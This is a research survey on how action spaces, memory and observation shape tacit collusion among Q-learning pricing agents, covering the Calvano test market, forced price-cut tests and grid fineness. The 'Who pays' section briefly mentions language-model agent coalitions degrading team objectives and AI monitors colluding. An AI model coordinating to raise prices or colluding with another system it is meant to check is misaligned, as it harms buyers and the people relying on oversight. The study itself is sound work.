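# How action spaces, observations and memory shape coordination among learning agents

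## What does a designer choose, and what counts as coordination against a third party?

A learning agent is a computer program that tries actions, records what each one earned, and comes to prefer those that earned most. Firms use such programs to set prices, and researchers also have them harvest simulated fish stocks, trade and work in teams. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the vendors had already automated their pricing by 2015.

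When learning agents interact repeatedly, they can settle on a pattern that gives all of them higher rewards than independent play would. Two sellers, for instance, may both learn to charge high prices without being told to or exchanging messages, and buyers then pay more. The same ability can also do good, as when fishers who share a lake all catch less and the fish stock survives.

The designer of a learning agent must decide in advance which actions it can take, what it can observe and how far back it remembers. These choices determine which strategies the agent can carry out, and therefore whether it could coordinate with others.

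### Two sellers and their settings

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) uses a market with two firms, say online booksellers with the same stock. In every period, they simultaneously choose either a low price or a high one. Each earns 2 if both choose the low price and 4 if both choose the high price. If they choose differently, the cheaper seller earns 6 and the more expensive one earns 1. Whatever the rival does, a seller earns more in that period by charging the low price (2 against 1, or 6 against 4), so in a single round both charge it. This outcome is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. Both would earn more if they both charged the high price, and because the game repeats, each can respond in the next period to what the other does in this one.

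Four terms describe what the designer of a bookseller's pricing agent has to fix.

- The *action space* is the set of moves the agent may choose from, here two prices. A pricing agent's action space is a *price grid*, which has a span (from the lowest price to the highest) and a fineness (the number of prices).
- The *state* is the information on which the agent conditions its next action. Harrington uses the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives four possible states.
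- The *memory length*, written k, is the number of past periods that the state includes. Here k is 1. An agent with k = 0 would have only one state and would charge the same price whatever had just happened.
- The *observation window* is what the agent can see, how far it sees and with what delay. The booksellers see both prices, one period late.

The window and the memory length can vary separately. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, define a state space as any sorting of recent histories into groups, where the agent treats all histories in the same group alike. An agent that remembers five periods but sees only its own prices has a long memory and a narrow window. It can tell whether the rival undercut only from any effect the rival's behaviour had on the agent's own prices.

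A strategy assigns an action to every state. With four states and two prices, there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. One always charges the low price. Another, which Harrington describes, charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period and the low price if they didn't, so an undercut leads to one period of low prices and then a return to high ones. Without memory, only two strategies remain, always low and always high, and neither can respond to an undercut.

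Design choices could therefore work as safeguards. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat reducing collusion as a matter of changing the game the agents play. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems can fail in groups, lists the agents' actions, observations and rewards among the parts of the game that a designer could change.

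### The standard test market

Two prices make a clear example but a poor market. Calvano and colleagues built a richer one, which many later experiments reuse. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. Buyers divide themselves between the two products and buying nothing, according to a formula that economists call logit demand. With the baseline numbers filled in, seller 1 sells

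q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 2 stands for the quality of the product. The 0.25 measures how different buyers find the two products; a smaller number would make them quicker to switch to the cheaper one. The final 1 represents buyers who walk away from both.

In this market the one-shot Nash price is about 1.473. The monopoly price, which maximises the two sellers' joint profit, is about 1.925. Any price above 1.473 is therefore supracompetitive. At the Nash price each seller sells 0.471 units at a margin of 0.473, for a profit of 0.223. The same arithmetic gives the other outcomes that matter, including the best that seller A can do for one period if seller B stays at the monopoly price:

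| Prices | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price, 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both at the monopoly price, 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A undercuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The payoffs here have the same structure as in the booksellers' dilemma. Both sellers benefit from high prices, but either can gain for a period by undercutting the other, and the undercut seller does worse than it would under competition.

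The grid has fifteen equally spaced prices, about 0.039 apart. It runs from about 1.43 to 1.97, extending below the Nash price and above the monopoly price by a tenth of the gap between them. Memory length is 1, and each agent sees both of last period's prices exactly. Calvano and colleagues argue that such exact observation is realistic for many online marketplaces, since Amazon lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product with an automated query.

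### How the agents learn

Each seller runs Q-learning, a learning rule that keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each price. An entry, written Q(s, a), is the agent's running estimate of the long-run payoff from charging price a in state s. The agent starts with no knowledge of costs, demand or the rival, and its entries begin at the value they would have if the rival priced at random forever. In each period it then does the following:

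1. It finds the row for the current state s.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row. With probability ε it explores, which means that it charges a price at random to learn what happens.
3. It collects the period's profit π. The two new prices form the next state, s′.
4. It revises the one entry it has just used and leaves every other entry alone.

The revision follows the rule

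new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × (highest entry in row s′) ].

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much a payoff next period is worth today. In the main experiment, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Suppose an entry stands at 6.00, the seller earns 0.34, and the best entry in the next row is 6.20. This experience implies a value of 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.23, so the entry moves 15 percent of the way there, to about 6.03. The δ term makes foresight possible. If undercutting tends to lead to states where profits are poor, the low entries in those rows gradually lower the entry for undercutting.

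Each agent picks a random price with probability ε = e^(−βt), where t counts periods and β is 0.000004. This probability starts at 100 percent and falls to about 67 percent after 100,000 periods, about 14 percent after 500,000, and under 2 percent after a million. Because the rival is learning too, each agent is estimating payoffs in a market that keeps changing. No theorem guarantees that two such agents will converge, so Calvano and colleagues ran each pair until neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all pairs met this criterion, after 400,000 to several million periods depending on how much they explored.

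### The headline result and two ways to score it

Calvano and colleagues score outcomes by the *profit gain*:

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

Over 1,000 training sessions, the agents' profit averaged 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, so they captured 85 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could have made. When the team varied the learning rate and the exploration schedule across 10,000 combinations, the average stayed between about 70 and 90 percent. The form of the coordination varied much more. Only about 28 percent of sessions ended with both agents charging the same constant price. In another 37 percent, each agent held a different constant price, and in the rest prices cycled, usually between two values.

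Other work uses a *price index*, which applies the same scaling to prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the market, trained 1,024 pairs and found an average price index of 0.668. This is nearly the same result as a profit gain of 0.85, because profit rises steeply as the sellers leave the Nash price and hardly at all as they approach the monopoly price. A partial price rise therefore captures most of the available profit. If both sellers charge the price halfway between Nash and monopoly, the price index is 0.5 by construction, while Eschenbaum and Meylahn report a profit gain of 0.70. If both charge 1.77, the demand formula gives a price index of about 0.66 and a profit gain of about 0.86. Comparing a price index directly with a profit gain can therefore make similar results appear to disagree.

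A small positive profit gain is also weak evidence of coordination, because the exact Nash price is not on the grid. Sellers who compete as hard as the grid allows can have a profit gain anywhere from −2 to 12 percent, depending on whether they round the Nash price down or up.

### How large the table grows

A state lists one price for each of n sellers in each of k remembered periods. Each of these nk prices can take m values, so there are m^(nk) states. The table has one entry for each of the m actions in every state, which makes m^(nk+1) entries. In the baseline, m = 15, n = 2 and k = 1, which gives 15² = 225 states and 15³ = 3,375 entries. The table for Harrington's booksellers has only four states and eight entries.

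Because k is in the exponent, the table grows exponentially with the length of memory. A second remembered period raises the baseline table to 50,625 states and 759,375 entries, the same number of entries as in a market of four sellers with one period of memory. Q-learning updates one entry per period, so each entry in a larger table gets fewer updates on average unless training lasts longer. A designer who lengthens the memory or makes the grid finer therefore allows the agent to express more strategies, but the agent learns less about each one.

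These effects are easy to confuse in experiments with more sellers. Calvano and colleagues found an average profit gain of 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Economic theory predicts a decline, since collusion is harder to sustain among many firms. But the team had kept the exploration schedule fixed while the table grew from 3,375 entries to about 50,000 and then to over 750,000. When they gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose to nearly 75 percent, so about half of the apparent effect of the third seller came from insufficient training.

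### Why memory should matter

Suppose both sellers follow what economists call a grim trigger strategy: charge the monopoly price as long as everyone has done so, and after any undercut charge the Nash price forever. Write π_M for the monopoly profit, π_N for the Nash profit and π_D for the profit from the best one-period undercut. A seller that complies earns π_M in every period, which is worth π_M / (1 − δ) today. A seller that undercuts earns π_D once and π_N ever after, worth π_D + δπ_N / (1 − δ). Complying pays at least as well when

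δ ≥ (π_D − π_M) / (π_D − π_N).

With the profits from the test market, the numerator is about 0.074 and the denominator about 0.189, so the threshold is 0.39 (Calvano and colleagues give about 40 percent). At the δ of 0.95 that they used, compliance is worth 6.75 and undercutting 4.65. A temporary punishment can also deter undercutting. One period at the Nash price costs the undercutter 0.337 − 0.223 = 0.115 (before rounding) in the next period, which outweighs the gain of 0.074 once δ exceeds about 0.65.

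The threat is credible because once one seller charges the Nash price, the other can do no better than charge it too. It also requires remembering only the last period's prices. Each seller charges the monopoly price if both did so last period, and the Nash price otherwise. After an undercut, both sellers therefore charge the Nash price in every later period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked this by hand-coding a permanent-punishment rule in a table of 225 states and fifteen prices, the same size as the trained agents' tables, and the rule worked as intended.

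With k = 0, the rival's price tomorrow cannot depend on anything that happened today, so undercutting brings 0.412 now and does not reduce later profit. No pair of memoryless strategies can therefore sustain the monopoly price in equilibrium, however patient the sellers are.

All this shows what rational sellers could sustain, but trial-and-error learners may not find it. One result suggests that the same logic partly applies to them. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, just below the threshold, the average profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent, close to what rounding on the grid alone can produce. But the profit gain began to fall well before δ reached the threshold and, contrary to theory, rose slightly again at still lower values. The team suspects that a lower δ also speeds up the revision of the table, which disturbs learning.

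### Who pays

A *third party* is someone outside the coordinating group whom the coordination harms. In the test market, the buyers are the third party. When prices rise from the Nash to the monopoly level, the share of buyers who buy neither product grows from about 6 percent to 27 percent, and the rest pay almost a third more. Economists usually measure buyers' welfare under logit demand as 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator of the demand formula. By that measure, the price rise makes buyers lose 0.388 per period while the two sellers together gain 0.229, so the remaining 0.159 of the buyers' loss goes to nobody.

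In other settings, different groups coordinate and different parties are harmed. When trading programs coordinate, the third party is the trader on the other side of the deal. In a team of language-model agents, it may be the team itself, or whoever set the team its task. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies coalitions of such agents that pursue a side goal and degrade the joint objective. Several proposals for making AI safe have one system check another, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that collusion between them would harm the people who rely on the check.

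In a shared fishery, by contrast, restraint helps everyone who depends on the lake. Each fisher gains by catching more, but all of them lose if the stock collapses. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models managed a fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution, even the best of fifteen models kept the resource alive in only 54 percent of runs. The successful runs would not normally be called collusion, but such an arrangement can still harm a third party if the fishers in it keep others out.

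*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, hypothesizes that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill should raise welfare overall, because cooperation helps the cooperators by definition and harm to outsiders is only a second-order effect. It names cartels among the exceptions. The argument depends on the skill being widely shared. In the test market, only the sellers can coordinate, buyers cannot bargain back, and the harm to buyers is larger than the sellers' gain. In the fishery, almost everyone affected is inside the cooperating group.

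Designers face a difficulty because the same mechanism may sustain both coordination that harms third parties and coordination that does not. Punishing those who deviate often sustains restraint in a commons, and it also sustains the monopoly price in the calculation above. A shorter memory or narrower view that stops two sellers from punishing each other could equally stop two boats from doing so. Whether a given restriction is a safeguard therefore depends on who is outside the group, and the agent's table does not contain that information.

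### Agreement, tacit collusion and prices that are merely high

Sellers can arrive at the same high price in ways that the law and economics treat very differently. In an *explicit agreement*, they communicate and assure each other of what they will do. Software may then only carry out the agreement. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes poster sellers on Amazon who agreed on prices and then wrote code to maintain them. Competition authorities handle such cases as ordinary price-fixing.

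In *tacit collusion* no such exchange takes place. Each seller keeps its price high because it has come to expect retaliation for undercutting. Harrington defines collusion solely as the use of strategies with a reward-punishment scheme, which rewards high prices with high prices and makes any undercut unprofitable. Under this definition, high prices result from collusion but don't prove it, since a government price floor would also raise prices.

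As Harrington reads it, American law forbids the process of agreeing, not high prices or collusion in this sense, and courts look for evidence that the firms communicated. This is partly because a court cannot see a manager's strategy and can hardly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react. Two agents that learn to retaliate by trial and error leave no such evidence, so most scholars conclude that they fall outside the law. Sethi (2026) disagrees in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that the assumptions that excuse tacit collusion among human managers do not carry over to algorithms. One relevant difference is that an authority can obtain a pricing program and test how it responds when a rival undercuts its price.

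Definitions of collusion from outside economics differ from those used in economics. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) uses a common definition, a coordinated departure from prescribed rules to gain an advantage at others' expense. This fits a coalition inside a team of agents, where someone has set the task, more easily than it fits two sellers whom no rule requires to compete.

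Prices can also be high without any threat from a rival. A seller may charge 1.77 because it never learned in training that 1.66 would earn more. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) separates learners that discover tit-for-tat from learners that reach high prices through statistical mistakes. Calvano and colleagues believe that their agents truly punish, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this. Buyers pay the same either way, but the remedy differs. Shortening an agent's memory can remove its means of retaliating, while an agent that has overlooked a profitable price cut needs better training, and a shorter memory helps with that only by giving the agent a smaller table to fill.

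## Do learning agents enforce high prices, or fail to discover better moves?

Two trained sellers that both charge about 1.78 in the test market could each earn more today by undercutting the other. They may keep their prices high because each has learned that undercutting starts a price war that costs more than the undercut gains, or because neither has learned what undercutting would earn.

The explanations differ in their predictions about training as well as memory. If retaliation keeps prices high, more training should leave them high or raise them, since retaliation takes time to learn. If the agents have overlooked profitable price cuts, prices should fall when the agents explore more or get information about prices they did not try.

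### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested for retaliation with an impulse-response test. After a pair of sellers had converged, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. The rival followed its learned strategy throughout, and the first seller returned to its own in the next period.

When both sellers started at 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. Across all starting prices, the seller that cut first lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

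Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment, partly because after small price cuts both sellers went lower still before recovering. They argue that a price war would produce this pattern, whereas a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would not first move further away from it. They also found that the learning rates and exploration schedules that produced harsher responses tended to produce higher profits (a correlation of 0.76). They never observed permanent punishment because, they explain, random exploration during training would soon have triggered it and trapped both sellers at low prices.

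The same pattern can arise without a working threat, however. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, built a counterexample in which two sellers can charge only the Nash price (low) or the monopoly price (high). Each follows a fixed rule:

| Last period's prices | A's next price | B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| A low, B high | Low | Low |
| A high, B low | High | High |
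| Both low | High | High |

Suppose both charge the high price and an experimenter forces A to undercut once. Both charge the low price in the next period, then return to the high price in the period after. A gains 0.030 from the undercut and then loses 0.115, so undercutting does not pay if δ is above about 0.27. This looks just like the result from the trained agents. But A never reacts when B undercuts. B could charge the low price in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.337, so no threat explains why B keeps its price high.

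Forcing B to cut its price would have revealed the problem here, but in general a tester would have to check every way either seller could deviate. With two prices there are only 256 pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could examine them all, but with fifteen prices the number of pairs has 530 digits.

They also trained 1,000 pairs in the two-price market. About 41 percent learned the strategy from Harrington's bookseller example, which answers an undercut with one period of low prices, and 2.4 percent learned grim trigger. More than half ended with strategies that were not in equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices came from pairs that did not enforce them.

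### The same test on 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the forced price cut on their 1,024 trained pairs in the fifteen-price market, with learning and exploration switched off. They got the same result as Calvano and colleagues. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of them. They then changed the test to see what the agents were responding to.

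When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, on average to about 1.51, even though it would have gained customers without a cut. Both prices then returned to their earlier levels. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that the cut could still be punishment, because a trigger strategy can respond to any departure from the usual prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, make the same point about grim trigger, but they find it puzzling that agents would learn by trial and error to punish price rises.

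The return to high prices is also weak evidence. Once learning is off, each period's prices determine the next period's. Since there are only 225 states, prices must eventually stay constant or repeat in a cycle, and either outcome is called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents (89.3 percent), every state led to the same attractor. Prices in those pairs return to it after any disturbance, so their return after an undercut does not show that a punishment has ended. Calvano and colleagues had reported almost the same fact for 92 percent of their sessions, but took it as evidence that the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

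To see how much of this comes from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers. Prices returned exactly to their earlier level in 70.4 percent of trials, against 99.2 percent for trained pairs, and took about 14 periods instead of 5. Training therefore makes the return faster and more reliable, but random strategies usually produce one too. This also weakens the argument from small cuts. Prices set by a table can jump to any level from one period to the next, so they can move further from their earlier level before returning, even without a price war.

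### Does undercutting pay?

Retaliation deters undercutting only if no undercut is profitable. The impulse-response test checks only one kind of undercut, in which a seller cuts its price once and then returns to its learned strategy. A seller could also keep its price low for longer, or cut again just as its rival's price recovers.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each agent's best response to its partner exactly. With the partner's strategy held fixed, a seller faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states. Dynamic programming solves it by finding the action in each state that maximizes current profit plus future value. Switching to the best response raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

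This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that in about half of their sessions the agents had reached a Nash equilibrium on the path they followed. On that path, the agents gave up only 0.2 percent of their payoff on average, and the researchers concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit them.

The two results may measure different things. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier procedure as measuring what a seller would gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which fits this reading, because letting the seller choose its best continuation would make the equations nonlinear. Small gains from single changes can add up. With δ at 0.95, an improvement worth 1 percent of discounted profit in every period is worth about 20 percent in total. Calvano and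 colleagues put the average loss across all states, including those the sellers never visit, at 1.8 percent. If that is also a loss per change, it is easily compatible with a total gain of 17.5 percent.

Some of the gap comes from incomplete training. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million periods, with the market reset every 10,000. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs without resets until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to show whether more exploration would remove the remaining gain.

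In the audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested how agents behave when a rival does punish, by pairing each agent with a scripted seller that played grim trigger. Both sellers started at the high price, so the agent only had to keep its price unchanged to sustain cooperation. But 77 percent of the agents undercut within four periods and never returned to cooperation. This is good evidence that the agents had not learned a general rule about avoiding retaliation. It is weaker evidence about how they treat their own partners, since they had never trained against a seller like this one.

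### Rematching trained agents

Firms would probably train pricing agents in simulation before using them in a real market, because learning takes so long. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at a discount factor δ of 0.95, everything earned after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1 percent to a firm's discounted profit, while the agents take at least 400,000 periods to converge. So it matters whether an agent can still coordinate with a partner it didn't train with.

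Calvano and colleagues paired converged agents with others they had not trained with. They switched exploration off but let the agents keep learning. The average profit gain initially fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then rose again. The agents settled at a profit gain somewhat below the original level, in less than a tenth of the time their original training took.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also switched learning off and paired agents with new partners. Across 2,000 new pairings, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The index was about as low (0.138) when both agents came from pairs that had converged to the same price, so the fall was not simply due to agents being used to different prices. These agents had evidently learned different responses to all the other prices. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had earlier found a similar collapse with twenty prices, though not among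 agents that saw only their own last price.

Both teams therefore accept that coordination is specific to the pair of sellers. I would not treat this as evidence against retaliation, because two sellers could punish each other effectively and still return to high prices through a sequence of moves that no other partner would follow.

The competing agents in the journal version of *Artificial Collusion* must have a lot in common. They use the same algorithm, settings and set of prices, and they start at the same moment. The paper suggests that firms might need an explicit agreement to arrange this, in which case ordinary cartel law would apply.

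### Why agents don't try the better plans

Exploration is heaviest at the start of training, when it is least useful for learning about a particular rival. In the baseline experiment of Calvano and colleagues, random exploration updates each table entry about 20 times on average, and many of these updates happen while the rival is also choosing prices mostly at random. A fully random rival doesn't retaliate, so the most profitable price against it is the same whatever happened in the previous period. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that this price is about 1.58.

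Strategies that punish become worthwhile only as exploration declines. In the two-price market, grim trigger is an equilibrium only when the probability of exploring is below about 52 percent, and the one-period punishment only when it is below about 29 percent. By then the agents increasingly stick to a few familiar prices, a pattern Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call a visitation funnel. The agents constantly update their estimates near the usual path but keep old estimates elsewhere, some based on only a few tries.

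Random exploration soon becomes unlikely to test complicated deviations. With the baseline schedule, the probability of exploring after a million periods is 1.8 percent, split among fifteen prices, so a seller tries any particular price by chance about once in 820 periods. It tries one particular price followed immediately by another only about once in 670,000 periods. A seller may never again try a plan that needs several unusual moves in a row, even if the plan would be profitable.

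Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the result is a self-confirming equilibrium. Each seller accurately estimates what happens when it charges its usual price, but its estimates for other prices may be wrong. It rarely charges those prices, so it has no reason to revise the estimates. If so, a larger table should make coordination harder, and the audit did find lower prices on finer grids.

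### High prices without retaliation

If ignorance alone can keep prices high, prices should stay high even when agents cannot retaliate. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) studied agents with no memory and no concern for future profit. Two sellers offer identical products that cost them 2 per unit, and buyers will pay up to 10. All buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split equally if prices are the same, so competition should push prices down almost to 2.

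Asker and colleagues gave the agents 100 prices to choose from. With ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the estimated value of the price an agent has just charged, the median price settled at 8.34, and no run ended below 5.06. When the agents also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updated those estimates too, all 100 runs converged to 2.13, a Nash price, after about 105 periods.

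Ordinary Q-learning can get stuck. Suppose both sellers charge 8.40 and share the market, earning 3.20 each. A seller would earn 6.30 by charging 8.30, but it may have tried that price earlier, when its rival was cheaper, and sold nothing. If this brought the entry for 8.30 below 3.20, the seller will not try that price again unless it explores. Meanwhile, earning 3.20 each round at 8.40 keeps confirming the entry for that price.

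Calvano and colleagues accepted in their 2023 paper that prices can stay high simply because agents are missing a chance to earn more. They call this *spurious* collusion, and reserve *genuine* collusion for high prices sustained by a reward-punishment scheme. But they blame the spurious kind on a way of exploring called optimistic initialization, which Asker and colleagues used in their experiment. The agents began with estimates higher than any profit they could earn, so each price they tried earned less than they had estimated, and they moved on to another.

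Calvano and colleagues compared optimistic initialization with random exploration from neutral starting estimates in a similar market with a cost of 1 and fifteen prices. Memoryless agents that explored at random almost always reached the lowest price above cost, about 1.07, while optimistic initialization again led to high prices. With one period of memory, random explorers competed when δ was low but earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit when δ was high. They also responded to forced undercuts, but optimistically initialized agents without memory or foresight did not.

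Asker and colleagues are less confident that exploration solves the problem. They gave agents optimistic starting estimates and added random exploration for twice as long as the agents had originally needed to converge, but the exploration lowered prices only to a limited extent. Building in the knowledge that demand falls as price rises lowered them much more. Adding competitors also lowered prices, and with five sellers prices showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level.

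Two agents' mistakes can also be linked by a different mechanism, which Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call spontaneous coupling. Suppose Harrington's booksellers have no memory and care only about today's profit. Both have been charging the low price and earning 2, so their estimates for it drift down towards 2. Each seldom tries the high price, so its estimate for that price is still, say, 3 from earlier. Once a seller's estimate for the low price falls below 3, it switches to the high price. Because the two sellers have had similar experiences, they may switch at about the same time. Both then earn 4, which raises their estimates for the high price. Eventually one tries the low price while exploring, earns 6 and goes back to charging it, and the cycle can begin again.

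*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) explains that, with moderate exploration, phases of cooperation alternate with phases of defection in this way. Banchio and Mantegazza consider this alternation a form of collusion because, from outside, it looks the same as a market where firms punish each other but cannot observe each other perfectly. Calvano and colleagues would call it spurious, and point out that it disappears with enough exploration or neutral starting estimates. Chica, Guo and Lerman report that Abada and Lambin reached a similar diagnosis in 2023, attributing seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than to the algorithms' sophistication.

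Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved in *Learning to Charge More*, first circulated in 2025, that agents can get stuck at high prices even without optimistic starting estimates. Their agents remember one period and start with every estimate in their table at zero. They choose at random at first, favouring prices with higher estimates, and stop exploring after T − 1 periods. If every seller happens to charge the same high price in all of those periods, the entry for that price grows, while the entries for undercutting stay at zero because nobody has tried it. After exploration ends, the sellers keep charging the high price and never try undercutting.

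The probability of this happening gives a lower bound on the probability that high prices become permanent. If there are m prices, the bound multiplies together, for every seller and every period of exploration, a factor of

1 / [ 1 + (m − 1) × e^(−y/τ) ].

Here y is a guaranteed minimum for the seller's estimate of the high price in that period, and τ measures how randomly the seller chooses. As the estimate grows or choices become less random, the factor approaches 1. So faster learning and less exploration both raise the bound.

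The bound is always positive but can be extremely small. In the first two periods y is zero, so each seller's factor is 1/m. With two sellers and fifteen prices, the bound is therefore at most 1 in 15⁴, or about 1 in 50,000. Chica and colleagues count only one of many paths to high prices, so the bound is not an estimate of how often high prices occur. The same argument works for the competitive price, so early luck can decide where prices end up. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that would produce grim trigger, so their theory allows for real punishment.

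### What each explanation still has to account for

Both sides agree that trained pairs reliably charge high prices, that a one-period undercut usually brings prices down and loses money, and that the coordination rarely survives a change of partner. They disagree about whether this amounts to enforcement. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) reviewed the wider literature in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* and concluded that how to properly identify collusion among learning agents is far from settled.

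If retaliation keeps prices high, it is hard to see why a better plan would raise profit by 10 to 17 percent. The agents may deter simple undercuts and miss complicated ones. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this but do not think it is enough to call the high price enforced.

The explanation from ignorance is also incomplete, because it does not account for why rivals respond to a disturbance so consistently by cutting their prices, when an untrained table could just as well contain a price rise. Early training may leave low prices in most rows of the table. Calvano and colleagues report that their agents' strategies, averaged across sessions, are almost flat at fairly competitive prices, so nearly any departure from a high price would lead to a lower one. But this is a conjecture, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the size of the response.

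The effect of foresight is harder to explain as a failure to discover better moves. Calvano and colleagues saw profit drop at a low δ with the table size unchanged, though δ's effect on learning may account for some of the drop. But Asker and colleagues also found prices above the Nash level among agents that remembered the last period, cared about the future and updated every price, including those they had not tried. They traced part of the increase to the threat of lower profits after an undercut. Prices were considerably higher when agents updated only the price they had charged, and a comparison with memoryless agents showed that much of the increase was not due to punishment. I think both mechanisms operate, in proportions that depend on how the agents learn.

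That makes experiments on memory harder to interpret. Calvano and colleagues found that memoryless agents earned only slightly more than rounding on the price grid would produce, as the retaliation account predicts. But removing memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15, so each entry gets 225 times as many updates on average over the same number of periods. Agents without memory can't punish price cuts, but they also have a much better chance of discovering profitable ones, so we can't tell from a fall in prices alone which change caused it.

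## Does a finer set of prices weaken or strengthen coordination?

Giving an agent more prices changes two things at once, which is also the problem with experiments that take away its memory. A finer grid lets sellers undercut each other by smaller amounts, and it enlarges the table that each seller has to fill. The size of the price steps matters even for sellers that know everything about the market, so its effect can be worked out before any learning takes place.

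### Why a coarse grid keeps prices above cost

Suppose two sellers offer the same item, which costs each of them 10. There are 100 buyers, who all go to the cheaper seller or split equally if the prices match. Prices must be whole numbers. If both sellers charge 12, each sells 50 units at a margin of 2 and earns 100. A seller that undercuts to 11 wins all 100 buyers at a margin of 1 and also earns 100, so it gains nothing. If both charge 13, each earns 150, and undercutting to 12 brings 200. Matching prices of 10, 11 or 12 are therefore one-shot Nash equilibria, but 13 is not. If the sellers can price in tenths, the highest equilibrium price falls from 12 to 10.2.

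More generally, when n sellers share the market at a margin M, each earns M/n per buyer, and a seller that undercuts by one step s earns M − s. Undercutting raises its profit only if M exceeds s × n/(n − 1), which for two sellers is two steps above cost. At or below that limit, sellers need no memory, foresight or threat to keep their prices up, because even the smallest possible cut would not raise their profit.

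In the standard test market the effect is small, because the products differ and a price cut never wins every buyer. With fifteen prices, rounding alone can produce a profit gain of at most 12 percent. With 100 prices over the same span, the steps shrink from 0.039 to 0.0055, and the demand formula implies that rounding can produce a gain of at most about 2 percent. Smaller steps should therefore lower the sellers' profit gain by at most about ten percentage points, unless they also affect learning.

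### Market makers and the tick

The effect is larger in the market that Cartea, Chang and Penalva model in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*. Market makers are traders who post a price at which they will sell a share, and they earn the markup over its underlying value. Exchanges accept only prices that are multiples of a minimum step, called the tick.

In the model, each market maker posts a markup a of up to 2, and one buyer arrives per round. The lowest markup is the most likely to win the trade but not certain to, because orders reach the exchange with random delays. A market maker's expected profit is

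a × e^(−μa) / [ sum of e^(−μa) over all market makers ].

The larger μ is, the more surely the lowest markup wins. If any markup were possible, two market makers would both choose 2/μ. With a tick of size t, every markup on the grid between

2t / (e^(μt) − 1) and 2t / (1 − e^(−μt))

is a one-shot equilibrium for the two of them. Take μ = 2, so that the markup without a grid would be 1. A tick of 1 gives limits of 0.31 and 2.31, so markups of 1 and 2 are both equilibria, and 2 is the highest markup available. A tick of 0.1 narrows the limits to 0.90 and 1.10, which leaves only 1.0 and 1.1. When μ is very large, the upper limit is two ticks, as in the whole-number example.

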